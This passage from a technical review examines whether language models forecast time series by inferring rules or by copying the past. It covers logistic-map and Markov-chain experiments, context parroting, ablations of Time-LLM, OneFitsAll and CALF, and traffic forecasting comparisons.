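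They compared two sets of probabilities, p and q, using the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(p·q), which is zero when the two are identical. If LLaMA-2 gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the clear road, the sum would be √0.35 + √0.06 + √0.02 = 0.978, and the distance would be 0.022.

Other sequences consisted of real numbers, which Liu and colleagues wrote with three digits each, much as in LLMTime. They rescaled every series to run from 1.50 to 8.50 so the number of digits never changed. Computing the full distribution for 1,000 values would take 100,000 runs of the model. Their algorithm avoids most of this work by reusing shared computations and working out the last digits only where the probability is high.

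Some of the rules are deterministic, so the correct distribution is a single value. The Bhattacharyya distance then depends only on the model's probability density at that value and fluctuates greatly. For these rules, the study instead used the squared difference between the mean of the model's distribution and the true next value.

### The logistic map

One of the deterministic rules is the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

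x' = r x (1 − x), with r = 3.9.

If x starts at 0.400, the next value is 3.9 × 0.400 × 0.600 = 0.936, and the one after that is 3.9 × 0.936 × 0.064 = 0.234. The table shows this sequence and a second one that starts at 0.401.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 0.400 | 0.936 | 0.234 | 0.698 | 0.822 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
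| Second sequence | 0.401 | 0.937 | 0.231 | 0.693 | 0.830 | 0.550 | 0.965 | 0.131 | 0.444 |
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.100 |

After eight steps, the gap is about 100 times its original size. Each step multiplies a small gap by roughly the slope of the curve, 3.9 × (1 − 2x), ignoring the sign. The slope is less than 1 when x is close to 0.5, so the gap shrinks there, as it does from step 5 to step 6. At x = 0.936, the slope is 3.4, so the gap grows. The gap grows on average, which makes the map chaotic. A forecaster who knows the exact rule but slightly misreads the last value will therefore soon be wrong.

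For this reason, Liu and colleagues scored predictions only one step ahead and gave the model each true value before it predicted the next. On the logistic map, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 put most of its probability close to the correct value, and its error fell rapidly as it received more of the sequence. The error also fell on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air currents with three variables, although LLaMA-2 received only one of them and needed several past values to make up for the other two.

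Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Textbooks contain the formula for the logistic map, but the starting points were random and the rescaling disguised the numbers. The random Markov chains had no published formula to recall.

### How the error falls with more history

On most of the systems, the error followed a power law,

L = (D / D_c)^α,

where D is the number of values in the prompt, D_c is a constant and α is negative. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, this is a straight line with slope α. Liu and colleagues call it an in-context scaling law, because the error falls with the length of the prompt in the way that training error falls with the amount of training data. They fitted α separately for each system. If α is −1, doubling the history halves L; if it is −0.5, halving L takes four times as much history. Both of their measures behave like squared errors, so an α of −1 means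 that the ordinary, unsquared error falls with exponent −0.5.

The error stopped falling after about 100 values in only two systems, Brownian motion and geometric Brownian motion. Brownian motion is a random walk with normally distributed steps. In geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices, the steps grow with the price. Liu and colleagues point out that neither system settles into a stable range, so the model may treat older values as irrelevant. This is a reasonable guess, and it matters for finance because prices also wander.

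Even so, LLaMA-2 captured some features of the random walks. Its distribution for Brownian motion had the correct bell shape, and its predicted spread for geometric Brownian motion correctly rose with the price. Liu and colleagues obtained these spreads at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's probabilities somewhat sharper than usual. They chose this temperature because it gave more accurate spreads than other settings, a comparison that requires knowing the true spread.

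#### Simple models for comparison

A falling error is impressive only if simple methods do worse. For the Markov chains, Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 with two simple models. The unigram model counts how often each state occurs and ignores the current state, while the bigram model counts which states followed each state. The bigram model has an advantage because it assumes the chain's true structure, whereas the LLM has to infer that only the last state matters.

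On a noisy version of the logistic map, LLaMA-2 was compared with two one-step autoregressive models, which predict the next value from the current one alone. One was linear and could not fit the map's hump-shaped curve. The other was a small neural network, retrained from scratch for each length of history and designed with the knowledge that the noise was normally distributed. With a long history, LLaMA-2 did slightly better than this network, a strong result for a model with no training on the task and no information about the noise.

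*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) found no clear difference on a random three-state chain between Gemma 2B, a small LLM, and an estimator that counts transitions as the bigram model does. The paper also derived an upper bound on an LLM's error. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the length of the sequence, while the other reflects the difference between text and Markov chains and need not shrink. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B stayed close to the 1/√N rate, but the LLaMA-2 models deviated from it.

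The LLM clearly beat counting transitions when Zekri and colleagues divided a Brownian motion into 700 states. A table of transitions between 700 states has 490,000 entries, so most stay empty. Counting also treats states 350 and 351 as unrelated, so predicting a value near the last one will beat it. The result shows that the LLM uses numerical closeness, which is useful but much less than finding the rule.

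This may also explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who found that even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 hardly improved with more history on random Markov chains with more than nine states. A sequence of 1,000 steps contains about 100 transitions from each state of a ten-state chain, which is enough to estimate the transition probabilities roughly, so a shortage of data is not the obvious cause. In a random chain, neighbouring states have unrelated transition probabilities, so the model can use only the counts.

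### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe a forecasting rule with no training and no equations. It finds the earlier stretch of the history that most resembles the latest one and copies what came next:

1. Take the last D values of the history.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out the most recent runs, and measure the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences).
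3. Choose the run with the smallest distance.
4. Copy the values that followed it. If the copy reaches the end of the history before the forecast is long enough, repeat it.

Take the first 13 values of the logistic map from 0.40, rounded to two decimals:

0.40, 0.94, 0.23, 0.70, 0.82, 0.57, 0.96, 0.17, 0.54, 0.97, 0.12, 0.42, 0.95.

With D = 2, the last run is (0.42, 0.95). The closest earlier run is (0.40, 0.94), at a distance of 0.02, and the next closest is (0.54, 0.97), at 0.12. The forecast is therefore 0.23, 0.70, 0.82, 0.57. The table compares it with a forecast that applies the true formula to the rounded last value.

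| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Copying | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| True formula | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Copying gets the general movement right for three steps and then fails, because the small mismatch at the start grows, as errors do in a chaotic system. A longer history would usually contain a closer match, so the copy would stay accurate for longer.

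Similar methods for forecasting chaotic systems date from 1987 and 1990. Zhang and Gilpin revived the idea after noticing that Chronos, Amazon's time-series foundation model, often forecast chaotic series by copying from its input.

#### Results against pretrained models

Zhang and Gilpin tested the rule on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Each model received 512 values, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next ten Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

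The comparison included six TSFMs, none of which is an LLM: Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, which was pretrained on chaotic systems. Copying had lower forecast error than all six and better reproduced the long-run distribution of values. One Lyapunov time ahead, its MAE was 0.233, against 0.297 for Chronos and 0.440 for TimesFM-2.0, on series scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Copying also needed about a millionth of the computation of Chronos.

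Results on four more complex systems were closer. The table gives the MAE over 50 steps.

| System | Copying | Best TSFM |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai-2.0) |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai-2.0) |
| 28 coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| 23 coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai-2.0) |

The ECG ranking also depends on the measure, since Moirai-2.0 and Time-MoE both had a lower squared error than copying.

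The TSFMs failed in different ways. Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended to flatten towards the average of the series, which limits the error for a model trained to minimise squared error but misses the oscillations. Chronos's forecasts kept oscillating and beat copying when histories were short, partly because Chronos could continue a local trend. However, Chronos could use at most 512 past values, while copying kept improving with longer histories. Newer TSFMs accept longer inputs, so these results may not hold for Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

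Copying does so well on these tests partly because a chaotic system of this kind keeps returning close to earlier states, and because a copied stretch of real history has realistic statistics. A growing business or a drifting exchange rate, by contrast, may never return to an earlier state.

The number of values in a history is also a poor measure of how much information it contains. When Zhang and Gilpin sampled the systems more finely, from 10 to 50 values per Lyapunov time, the same 512 values covered a shorter period, and copying stayed accurate for 1.41 Lyapunov times instead of 4.70. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect for a simplified attention model that learns linear relationships from examples. When neighbouring examples resemble each other, the model performs as if it had fewer examples. A scaling law that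 measures history length by the number of values therefore depends on the sampling rate as well as the model.

#### The same scaling law from copying

Copying also produces a power law. As the history grows, the closest match gets closer, and the one-step error shrinks in proportion. The rate depends on the dimension of the set of states the system visits. For a history of length L, the typical distance to the nearest match falls as 1/L if the states are spread along a line and as 1/√L if they fill a surface. In general, the exponent is −1/d, where d is the fractal dimension of the set, which need not be a whole number. Across the simulated systems, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with this prediction.

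So the scaling law that Liu and colleagues found on deterministic systems is not evidence that the model has inferred an equation. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that LLMs may forecast by similar copying, using induction heads, circuits that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They did not test this on an LLM.

They acknowledge that their explanation also does not cover the random Markov chains. Copying one match puts all the probability on one state, so it cannot approach the correct probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, however long the history. LLaMA-2 must be doing more than copying one match.

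### Learning a rule or reusing the past

Averaging what followed many similar moments, with more weight on the closest matches, is a middle option between copying and knowing the formula. Zhang and Gilpin show that copying is the extreme case of this averaging, in which the closest match gets all the weight. They also show that a simplified form of attention, the main operation in an LLM, computes such an average.

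In the logistic-map example, suppose each earlier run has weight exp(−distance² / 0.02). Three runs then have nearly all the weight. The values that followed them were 0.23, 0.17 and 0.12, and the weighted average is 0.19, which happens to be the true next value. The method doesn't use r or the formula. The same weights also give a spread of possible next values. On a Markov chain, weighting all exact matches equally is the same as counting transitions.

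*LLMs Learn Physical Rules of Dynamical Systems*, a later conference talk from the same group as the LLaMA-2 study, moves towards this view. It links the model's behaviour to kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on each observed value and adding them up. LLaMA-2 seems to adapt the width and shape of the bumps to the data. This would explain most of the 2024 results without an equation, but it is still a form of learning, because the estimate approaches the true transition probabilities as data accumulate.

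A better test would use a starting value with no close match in the history. A model that has learned the logistic map can predict what follows 0.30 even if the sequence has never been near 0.30, but a model that only copies what followed similar values cannot. Liu and colleagues did not map LLaMA-2's predictions over the whole range of x, because a sequence with arbitrary values added to the end would no longer follow the rule that generated it. Starting a new short sequence in the same prompt might avoid this problem.

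Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing whether models can infer hidden parameters or predict behaviour that the history does not contain. For instance, the logistic map's parameter r could rise slowly during the sequence. The map settles into alternating between two values when r is slightly below 3.45, and into a cycle of four values when r is slightly above it. A model that predicted the four-value cycle before seeing it would have done more than repeat patterns from the history.

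Studies of other systems give only partial evidence that LLMs do more than match patterns in the history. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that LLMs can model sequences well even when the underlying state is never shown. Counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last symbol is generally not enough to predict such sequences, but matching longer stretches of history could still work. Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, had LLMs continue quantities that vary in both space and time, feeding each prediction back in as input. Errors grew as a power of the number of steps, much as they do in standard numerical solvers. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports features inside LLMs that track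 the energy of a physical system during forecasting. This is the most suggestive of the three results, but energy also summarises how far and how fast the system moves, which would help a model find similar moments in the history.

The most direct comparison would be to run LLaMA-2, copying and weighted averaging on the same sequences and check whether LLaMA-2's errors grow with the distance to the nearest match. Neither main study did this. One tested an LLM's one-step-ahead forecasts without a copying baseline, and the other tested copying on many-step forecasts without an LLM.

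## Language models with a trained adapter

Unlike LLMTime, which writes a series out as text, other systems train an adapter that feeds the series to the LLM as vectors. The best known are Time-LLM, OneFitsAll (also called GPT4TS) and CALF, whose papers all reported good forecasts on standard benchmarks. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed the LLM from each system and found forecasts were usually no worse. A much larger study in 2026 found that the LLM does help on unseen datasets, but most of the benefit comes from two datasets and much of it depends on a text prompt.

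### From patches to a forecast

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, connected time series to a frozen LLaMA-7B in five steps:

1. Normalise. Treat each channel as a separate series and rescale its history to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Cut the history into patches, which are runs of consecutive values that may overlap. With T past values, patches of length L and a new patch every S steps, there are ⌊(T − L) / S⌋ + 2 patches. For the road sensor, 512 hours of counts in 16-hour patches that start every eight hours make 62 + 2 = 64 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector.
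3. Map the patches to the LLM's input space. Time-LLM condenses the vectors of LLaMA's vocabulary into a small set of "text prototypes". An attention layer compares each patch with the prototypes and replaces it with a weighted mixture of them. Jin and colleagues imagine prototypes that mean something like "short up" or "steady down", so a patch covering the morning rush might be mostly the first.
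4. Add a prompt. Ordinary text in front of the patches describes the dataset and the task. It also gives the history's minimum, maximum, median, direction of trend and five main lags (the delays at which the series most resembles itself).
5. Project to a forecast. The prompt and patches pass through LLaMA. Time-LLM discards the outputs for the prompt, and a linear layer turns the others into all H future values at once.

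Training changes only the parts around LLaMA. These parts have fewer than 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total. Training minimises the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

The other two systems use GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and also adjust some of its parameters.

| System | LLM | What enters the LLM | What training changes |
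|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA-7B | Patches as mixtures of text prototypes, after a text prompt | Input and output layers only |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | Patches, through a linear layer | Input and output layers, plus GPT-2's position vectors and normalisation layers |
| CALF | GPT-2 | Whole channels, one token each | Input and output layers, plus small matrices added to GPT-2's weights (LoRA) |

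CALF has two branches. One maps the series to word vectors and passes them through a frozen GPT-2, while the other uses a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training pushes the branches to agree, but only the second makes the final forecast.

### Zero-shot transfer between datasets

In their "zero-shot" tests, Jin and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and used it to forecast another. The four datasets record load and oil temperature from electricity transformers, hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. The table gives the MSE on ETTh2 after training on each of the other three. PatchTST is a transformer network that also uses patches but contains no LLM.

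| Training data | Time-LLM | OneFitsAll | PatchTST | LLMTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.353 | 0.406 | 0.380 | 0.992 |
| ETTm1 | 0.381 | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.992 |
| ETTm2 | 0.354 | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.992 |

LLMTime has the same score in every row because it doesn't train on any of these datasets. The other three systems all trained on data from electrical transformers, so their large lead is weak evidence of what LLaMA learned from text. In the last row, the training and test data even come from the same transformer, at different sampling rates.

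Time-LLM had the lowest error in all eight transfers that Jin and colleagues tested. But PatchTST, which has no LLM, beat the LLM-based OneFitsAll in seven of them, so a network can transfer well between these datasets without an LLM.

The result of such a test also depends heavily on the training data. Zhang, Feng and Li (2025), in *From Text to Time?*, trained an adapter around a frozen GPT-2 on one dataset at a time and tested it on ETTh1. Its MAE was 0.674 after training on exchange rates, 0.578 after training on weather, and 0.400 after training on household and business electricity use. Training on ETTh1 itself gave 0.402, so the electricity data worked just as well as ETTh1's own training data. A good zero-shot score may therefore only mean that the researchers chose a training set similar to the test data.

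### Removing the LLM

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the effect. In their main accuracy tests, Jin and colleagues replaced LLaMA with GPT-2, used fewer layers, or left out the prompt or the text prototypes. They included a version without an LLM in their speed comparison, but not in these accuracy tests.

Tan and colleagues built three alternatives to each of the three systems:

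- no LLM, so the encoded series goes straight to the output layer;
- a single attention layer in place of the LLM;
- a single transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small neural network, in place of the LLM.

The attention layer and the transformer block started with random weights, and Tan and colleagues trained them with the rest of the system. They used 13 datasets, including traffic, weather, flu cases, exchange rates and cash withdrawals, and averaged the errors over several forecast horizons. Using two error measures, MAE and MSE, gave 26 comparisons for each system. The table shows how often an ablation had the lower error. The last column is a separate count based on their rounded results.

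| Original system | Best of the three ablations was better | Version with no LLM was better |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

The middle column makes the LLM look worse than it is, because each original system is compared with three ablations. If all four versions differed only by chance, an ablation would come first in about three quarters of the 26 comparisons, or 19.5. OneFitsAll's result is almost exactly that. The ablations show that the LLM adds no reliable accuracy on these datasets, but they don't show that it does harm. Where an original system did win, its confidence interval often overlapped with that of an ablation.

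Time-LLM's 26 losses also depend on Tan and colleagues' run of the system, which was less accurate than the published one. On flu cases, for example, their MSE was 2.017, compared with 1.435 in the original paper. Time-LLM's published scores would beat the best ablation in nine of the 16 comparisons on the eight datasets that both studies used. Tan and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they ran all the versions under the same conditions. Still, such a large difference between two runs of the same system makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

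#### Computing costs

The difference in cost is much clearer. These are the sizes and training times for a 96-step forecast on the weather data:

| System | Parameters with LLM | Training time with LLM | Parameters without LLM | Training time without LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 6,642 million | 3,003 min | 0.2 million | 1.9 min |
| OneFitsAll | 86 million | 152 min | 4 million | 16 min |
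| CALF | 180 million | 12 min | 8 million | 2.3 min |

Time-LLM took just over two days to train, compared with about two minutes for the version without the LLM. Freezing LLaMA doesn't avoid the long training time, because every training example still has to pass through it. At prediction time, Time-LLM took on average 28 times as long as its ablations, while OneFitsAll took 2.3 times as long as its own and CALF 1.2 times.

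#### Random weights

Removing the LLM takes away both its architecture and what it learned from text. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's architecture but replaced GPT-2's pretrained weights with random ones. They compared four versions on eight datasets using two measures, for 16 comparisons in total. The version with random weights and further training was best in eight, the pretrained version without LoRA training in five, and the original CALF in three.

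The fourth version had random weights that never changed. It was never the best, but its MSE was within 4% of the original's on all eight datasets. The trained layers around GPT-2 evidently accounted for nearly all of the accuracy.

*Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) similarly reports that Time-LLM forecast better with random weights than with LLaMA's pretrained weights on every dataset in the comparison.

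#### Shuffled inputs

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the LLM helps a system use the order of the values. If it does, shuffling the history should raise the full system's error more than that of the ablations. On ETTh1, a complete shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its three ablations by 50% to 56%, so the ablations depended on order about as much as the full system did.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the LLM-based systems were no more vulnerable to shuffling than their ablations, but the flu data don't fully support this. On that dataset, completely shuffling the history raised Time-LLM's error by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for its ablations. Shuffling only half the history, swapping its two halves or masking values also raised Time-LLM's error more than the ablations' error. OneFitsAll and CALF showed no such consistent difference. The flu dataset has only 966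 weekly values, so this is weak evidence that LLaMA makes special use of order.

#### Less training data

The LLM showed no overall benefit in tests of two models with little training data, where it might be more useful. With 10% of the usual data, Time-LLM and its version without the LLM were about equally accurate, and CALF did worse than its version without the LLM in most comparisons.

Tan and colleagues then built a simple forecaster that normalises the series, cuts it into patches, applies one attention layer and projects the result to a forecast. It was about as accurate as the LLM-based systems on the smaller datasets. This suggests that much of those systems' success came from patches and attention, which do not need an LLM.

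### Why small benchmarks can hide the LLM's effect

Zhang, Feng and Li argue that these ablations cannot show how much an LLM can contribute. An adapter trained on data from the same source as the test set can learn to forecast that source regardless of what lies between its input and output layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared three networks with GPT-2's architecture. One had GPT-2's text-trained weights, another had weights trained on time series, and the third had diagonal weight matrices that passed the input through almost unchanged. They froze these weights and trained new input and output layers on each small dataset. The three networks forecast about equally well.

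This does not undermine Tan and colleagues' practical conclusion, because someone with enough training data for such a benchmark can leave out the LLM. But measuring the LLM's own contribution requires a test in which the adapter cannot be fitted to the target data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on about 100 million samples from a large public collection and tested on seven datasets that were not in it. They compared three versions of the same architecture:

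- **Frozen GPT-2:** only the input and output layers train on time series.
- **Retrained middle:** the input and output layers come from the first version and stay fixed, while the transformer layers start again from random weights and train on time series.
- **Fully trained:** every part starts from random weights and trains on time series.

They also tested a small linear model in place of the transformer on five of the datasets. The table gives the MSE for 96-step forecasts.

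| Test data | Frozen GPT-2 | Retrained middle | Fully trained | Small linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.417 | – |
| ETTh2 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| ETTm1 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.434 | – |
| ETTm2 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.508 | 0.708 |
| Electricity | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Exchange rates | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.205 |

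The fully trained version beat frozen GPT-2 on every dataset. Replacing only the text-trained layers in the middle improved five of the seven results, even though the input and output layers had adapted to GPT-2, not the new weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two exceptions, ETTh2 and ETTm2, to noise and shifts in the data, which favour models that rely on the recent past. The small linear model did best on ETTm2.

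Frozen GPT-2 did far better than the diagonal network, which, now without any training on the target data, had an MSE of 0.802 on ETTh1 and 0.553 on exchange rates. Frozen GPT-2 also clearly beat the linear model on traffic and exchange rates but lost to it narrowly on the other three datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much time-series training would match the benefit of GPT-2's text training. They retrained the middle on increasing amounts of data until it matched frozen GPT-2, which took between 15 and 50 million samples, depending on the test dataset. The full training set has 100 million samples, so the text training made a real but modest contribution.

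Larger LLMs did not reduce forecasting error much. LLaMA3-8B had a lower MSE than GPT-2 on ETTm1 and traffic, but a higher MSE on the other five datasets. Jin and colleagues had found that LLaMA-7B reduced Time-LLM's error by about 15% compared with GPT-2, but they trained and tested on the same small datasets.

### A larger test with unseen datasets

In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) replied to the sceptics with a much larger experiment. They argued that earlier studies used too little data, often kept only some of the LLM's layers, and mostly tested on familiar datasets. Their 62 datasets contained more than 8 billion observations. They trained on 55 and reserved the other seven for testing, including datasets on wind and solar power, air quality and NASDAQ share prices. Their LLM was GPT-2 with all its layers.

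Pre-alignment and post-alignment are two ways to feed patches of a time series into GPT-2. In pre-alignment, an attention layer first maps the patches to a condensed set of word vectors, much as in Time-LLM, and GPT-2 stays frozen. Post-alignment skips this step and trains GPT-2 itself on the time series. Both versions also receive a text prompt that describes the dataset and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the series' history.

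#### Why removal is the right comparison

With pre-alignment, GPT-2's pretrained weights gave a lower MSE than random weights on all 17 test datasets, ten familiar and seven unseen. This is weaker evidence that text training helps than it seems, because a frozen network with random weights is a handicap. It transforms the patches arbitrarily, and the layers around it have to work with its output.

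On all 17 datasets, removing the LLM gave a lower MAE than using a frozen LLM with random weights. On electricity use, the MSE was 0.184 with random weights, 0.168 with pretrained weights and 0.158 with no LLM. Pretrained weights can therefore beat random weights and still make the system worse than it would be with no LLM, so a user deciding whether to include an LLM needs the comparison with no LLM.

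In that comparison, pretrained GPT-2 had a lower MSE on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven unseen ones. The average MSE on the unseen datasets was 0.524 with GPT-2 and 0.761 without it, a reduction of 31%. This is the best evidence so far that a text-trained LLM can improve an adapter-based forecaster.

Most of the average improvement comes from two of the seven datasets. On NASDAQ prices, the MSE fell from 1.854 to 0.735, which accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. Wind power accounts for another quarter. On the remaining five datasets, the average MSE fell by only about 5%, from 0.405 to 0.383. The NASDAQ dataset also has only 1,244 time steps, so a test with 512 steps of history and a 720-step horizon has at most 13 possible starting points, and the forecasts overlap almost completely.

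#### The effect of the prompt

Leaving out the prompt raised the average MSE on the unseen datasets from 0.524 to 0.673, eliminating about 63% of GPT-2's advantage over the version with no LLM. That version appears to receive no prompt either, since it has nothing to process text. If so, removing the LLM also removes information about the sampling rate, the kind of data and the original scale of the values. A fairer comparison would give the version without an LLM the same information in numerical form.

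The wording of a prompt matters much less when a system trains and tests on the same source. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025), randomly replacing all the prompt's text changed the MSE by 2% or less in seven of eight tests on ETTh1 and ETTh2, and raised it by 13% in the other. A description of the data adds little if the adapter has already learned from that data. Repeating this test on Qiu and colleagues' unseen datasets would help show whether GPT-2 uses the meaning of the description.

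#### Text training with a trainable LLM

Post-alignment allows a fairer test of text training, because the randomly initialized model can also be trained on the time series. Starting from GPT-2's pretrained weights gave a lower MSE than starting from random weights on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven unseen ones. The margin was large on wind power (0.963 against 1.324) and small on NASDAQ prices (0.749 against 0.793). Qiu and colleagues used only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

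Zhang and colleagues had run a similar comparison without text prompts and found almost no difference between pretrained and random starting weights. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's text training mainly helps the system use the prompt and helps less with the numbers.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether mapping patches to word vectors helps. When Zhang and colleagues added Time-LLM's attention layer to their frozen GPT-2, errors rose on all seven datasets, and the MSE on electricity rose from 0.263 to 0.896. Qiu and colleagues found that pre-alignment beat post-alignment on six of the seven unseen datasets. But their pre-aligned and post-aligned versions also differ in whether GPT-2 is trained, so this result does not isolate the effect of the mapping.

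#### When GPT-2 helps

Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained weights helped most on series whose distribution changes over time, and confirmed this on artificial series. On more stable data, such as electricity use and traffic, the version without an LLM was often better.

They also trained a router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. With pre-alignment, the router sent 14% of patches through GPT-2 on electricity use and 84% on air quality. When GPT-2 had random weights, the share on air quality fell to 25%. The router tended to use GPT-2 where doing so reduced the error. This fits the main results but does not explain what GPT-2 does with those patches.

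#### Comparison with time-series foundation models

The pre-aligned system beat the TSFMs Chronos, UniTS and Moirai on five of the seven unseen datasets. Moirai was slightly better on the other two. All three TSFMs are early models from 2024, so the result does not show that adding an LLM is better than using a current TSFM such as Chronos-2.

The evidence supports using an LLM with an adapter mainly when the target data are unfamiliar and changeable and a text description is available. For a single dataset with enough training data, a small network is usually as accurate and needs much less compute.

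### Why prompted LLMs are a separate case

These studies test whether a network trained on text is useful as the middle part of a forecaster. A prompted LLM such as LLMTime handles both input and output differently.

LLMTime gives the LLM digits, whose vectors it learned during its text training. An adapter produces new vectors instead. Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors from their adapter lay almost entirely outside the region occupied by GPT-2's vocabulary, so GPT-2 was processing inputs unlike any in its training. Its poor results with that adapter don't show that an LLM would do equally badly at continuing written numbers.

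Time-LLM and similar systems also produce forecasts differently from LLMTime. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that these systems use a linear layer to predict the whole horizon in one pass. This prevents early mistakes from affecting later steps, but it doesn't use the LLM's ability to generate a sequence. LLMTime does use that ability, so its errors can build up as each predicted value becomes part of the input for the next.

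The positive results don't apply to prompted LLMs either. Qiu and colleagues found an improvement in a system first trained on 55 time-series datasets, whereas a prompted LLM has only its earlier training and the prompt. Almost all the adapter studies also used GPT-2 or LLaMA models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the LLMs people prompt today.

Researchers also cannot repeat the main ablation on a prompted LLM, because removing the LLM leaves no forecaster. Instead, they have to compare its forecasts with those of other methods given the same history, as Park and colleagues did with their small linear models. In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that LLMs extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models.

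## Traffic and human movement

In direct tests so far, frozen LLMs usually had two to four times the error of models trained on traffic data, although the daily and weekly repetition of road traffic would seem to suit them. They did better at predicting which place a person will visit next, where prompted LLMs came close to models trained in the same city. Many other "zero-shot" results in this field come from systems trained in one place and tested in another. Those results show transfer between datasets, not forecasting by a model trained only on text.

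### What a single sensor's counts leave out

Commuting gives traffic strong cycles. Leng, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured these cycles in *TransLLM* by splitting each series into waves of different lengths and dividing the strength of the largest wave by the average level of the series. Scores were much higher and more uniform across the 170 sensors of PEMS08, a Californian road network, than for electric-car charging across 247 areas of Shenzhen.

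Traffic is harder to forecast when conditions at one sensor affect those at others. A queue at one sensor can reach the next one upstream a few minutes later, and an accident can disrupt the usual pattern at any time. Specialised forecasting models often use graph neural networks, which link each sensor to its neighbours and combine their data. A frozen LLM typically gets one sensor's counts as text, so its input contains no sign of a jam that hasn't reached that sensor yet.

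The history is often short as well. In one case that Leng and colleagues print, the model is given 12 counts at five-minute intervals, from 11 p.m. to midnight on a Thursday, and must forecast the next 12. The table shows four of the 12 forecast steps and the MAE over all 12, calculated from the printed numbers. It also includes two naive forecasts for comparison, which are not from the paper.

| Forecast | 0:00 | 0:20 | 0:35 | 0:55 | MAE |
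|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 45 | 36 | 33 | 33 | |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 63 | 75 | 54 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58 | 79 | 54 | 36 | 21.6 |
| Copy of the previous hour | 62 | 81 | 56 | 37 | 23.8 |
| Last count repeated | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 6.0 |
| TransLLM (trained on traffic) | 49 | 33 | 29 | 31 | 3.2 |

DeepSeek-v3 repeated the previous hour's counts, lowering each by one to five vehicles. GPT-4o predicted that traffic would rise until 0:35, although the counts had been falling and the prompt gave the time. Repeating the last count would have been far more accurate than either forecast.

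This is one example, chosen to illustrate TransLLM's strengths. The printed prompt also refers to vectors from a separate traffic model, which a general LLM cannot read. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 received that wording, it may have made their answers worse.

### Direct tests of unchanged LLMs

In *Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five LLMs, without fine-tuning, on predicting 12 hours of traffic from the previous 12. They used two hourly datasets, one from 100 road sensors in San Diego in late 2019 and the other counting taxis entering and leaving areas of Beijing. They compared these models with xTP-LLM, a Llama 2 7B model they had fine-tuned on 2018 traffic data from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

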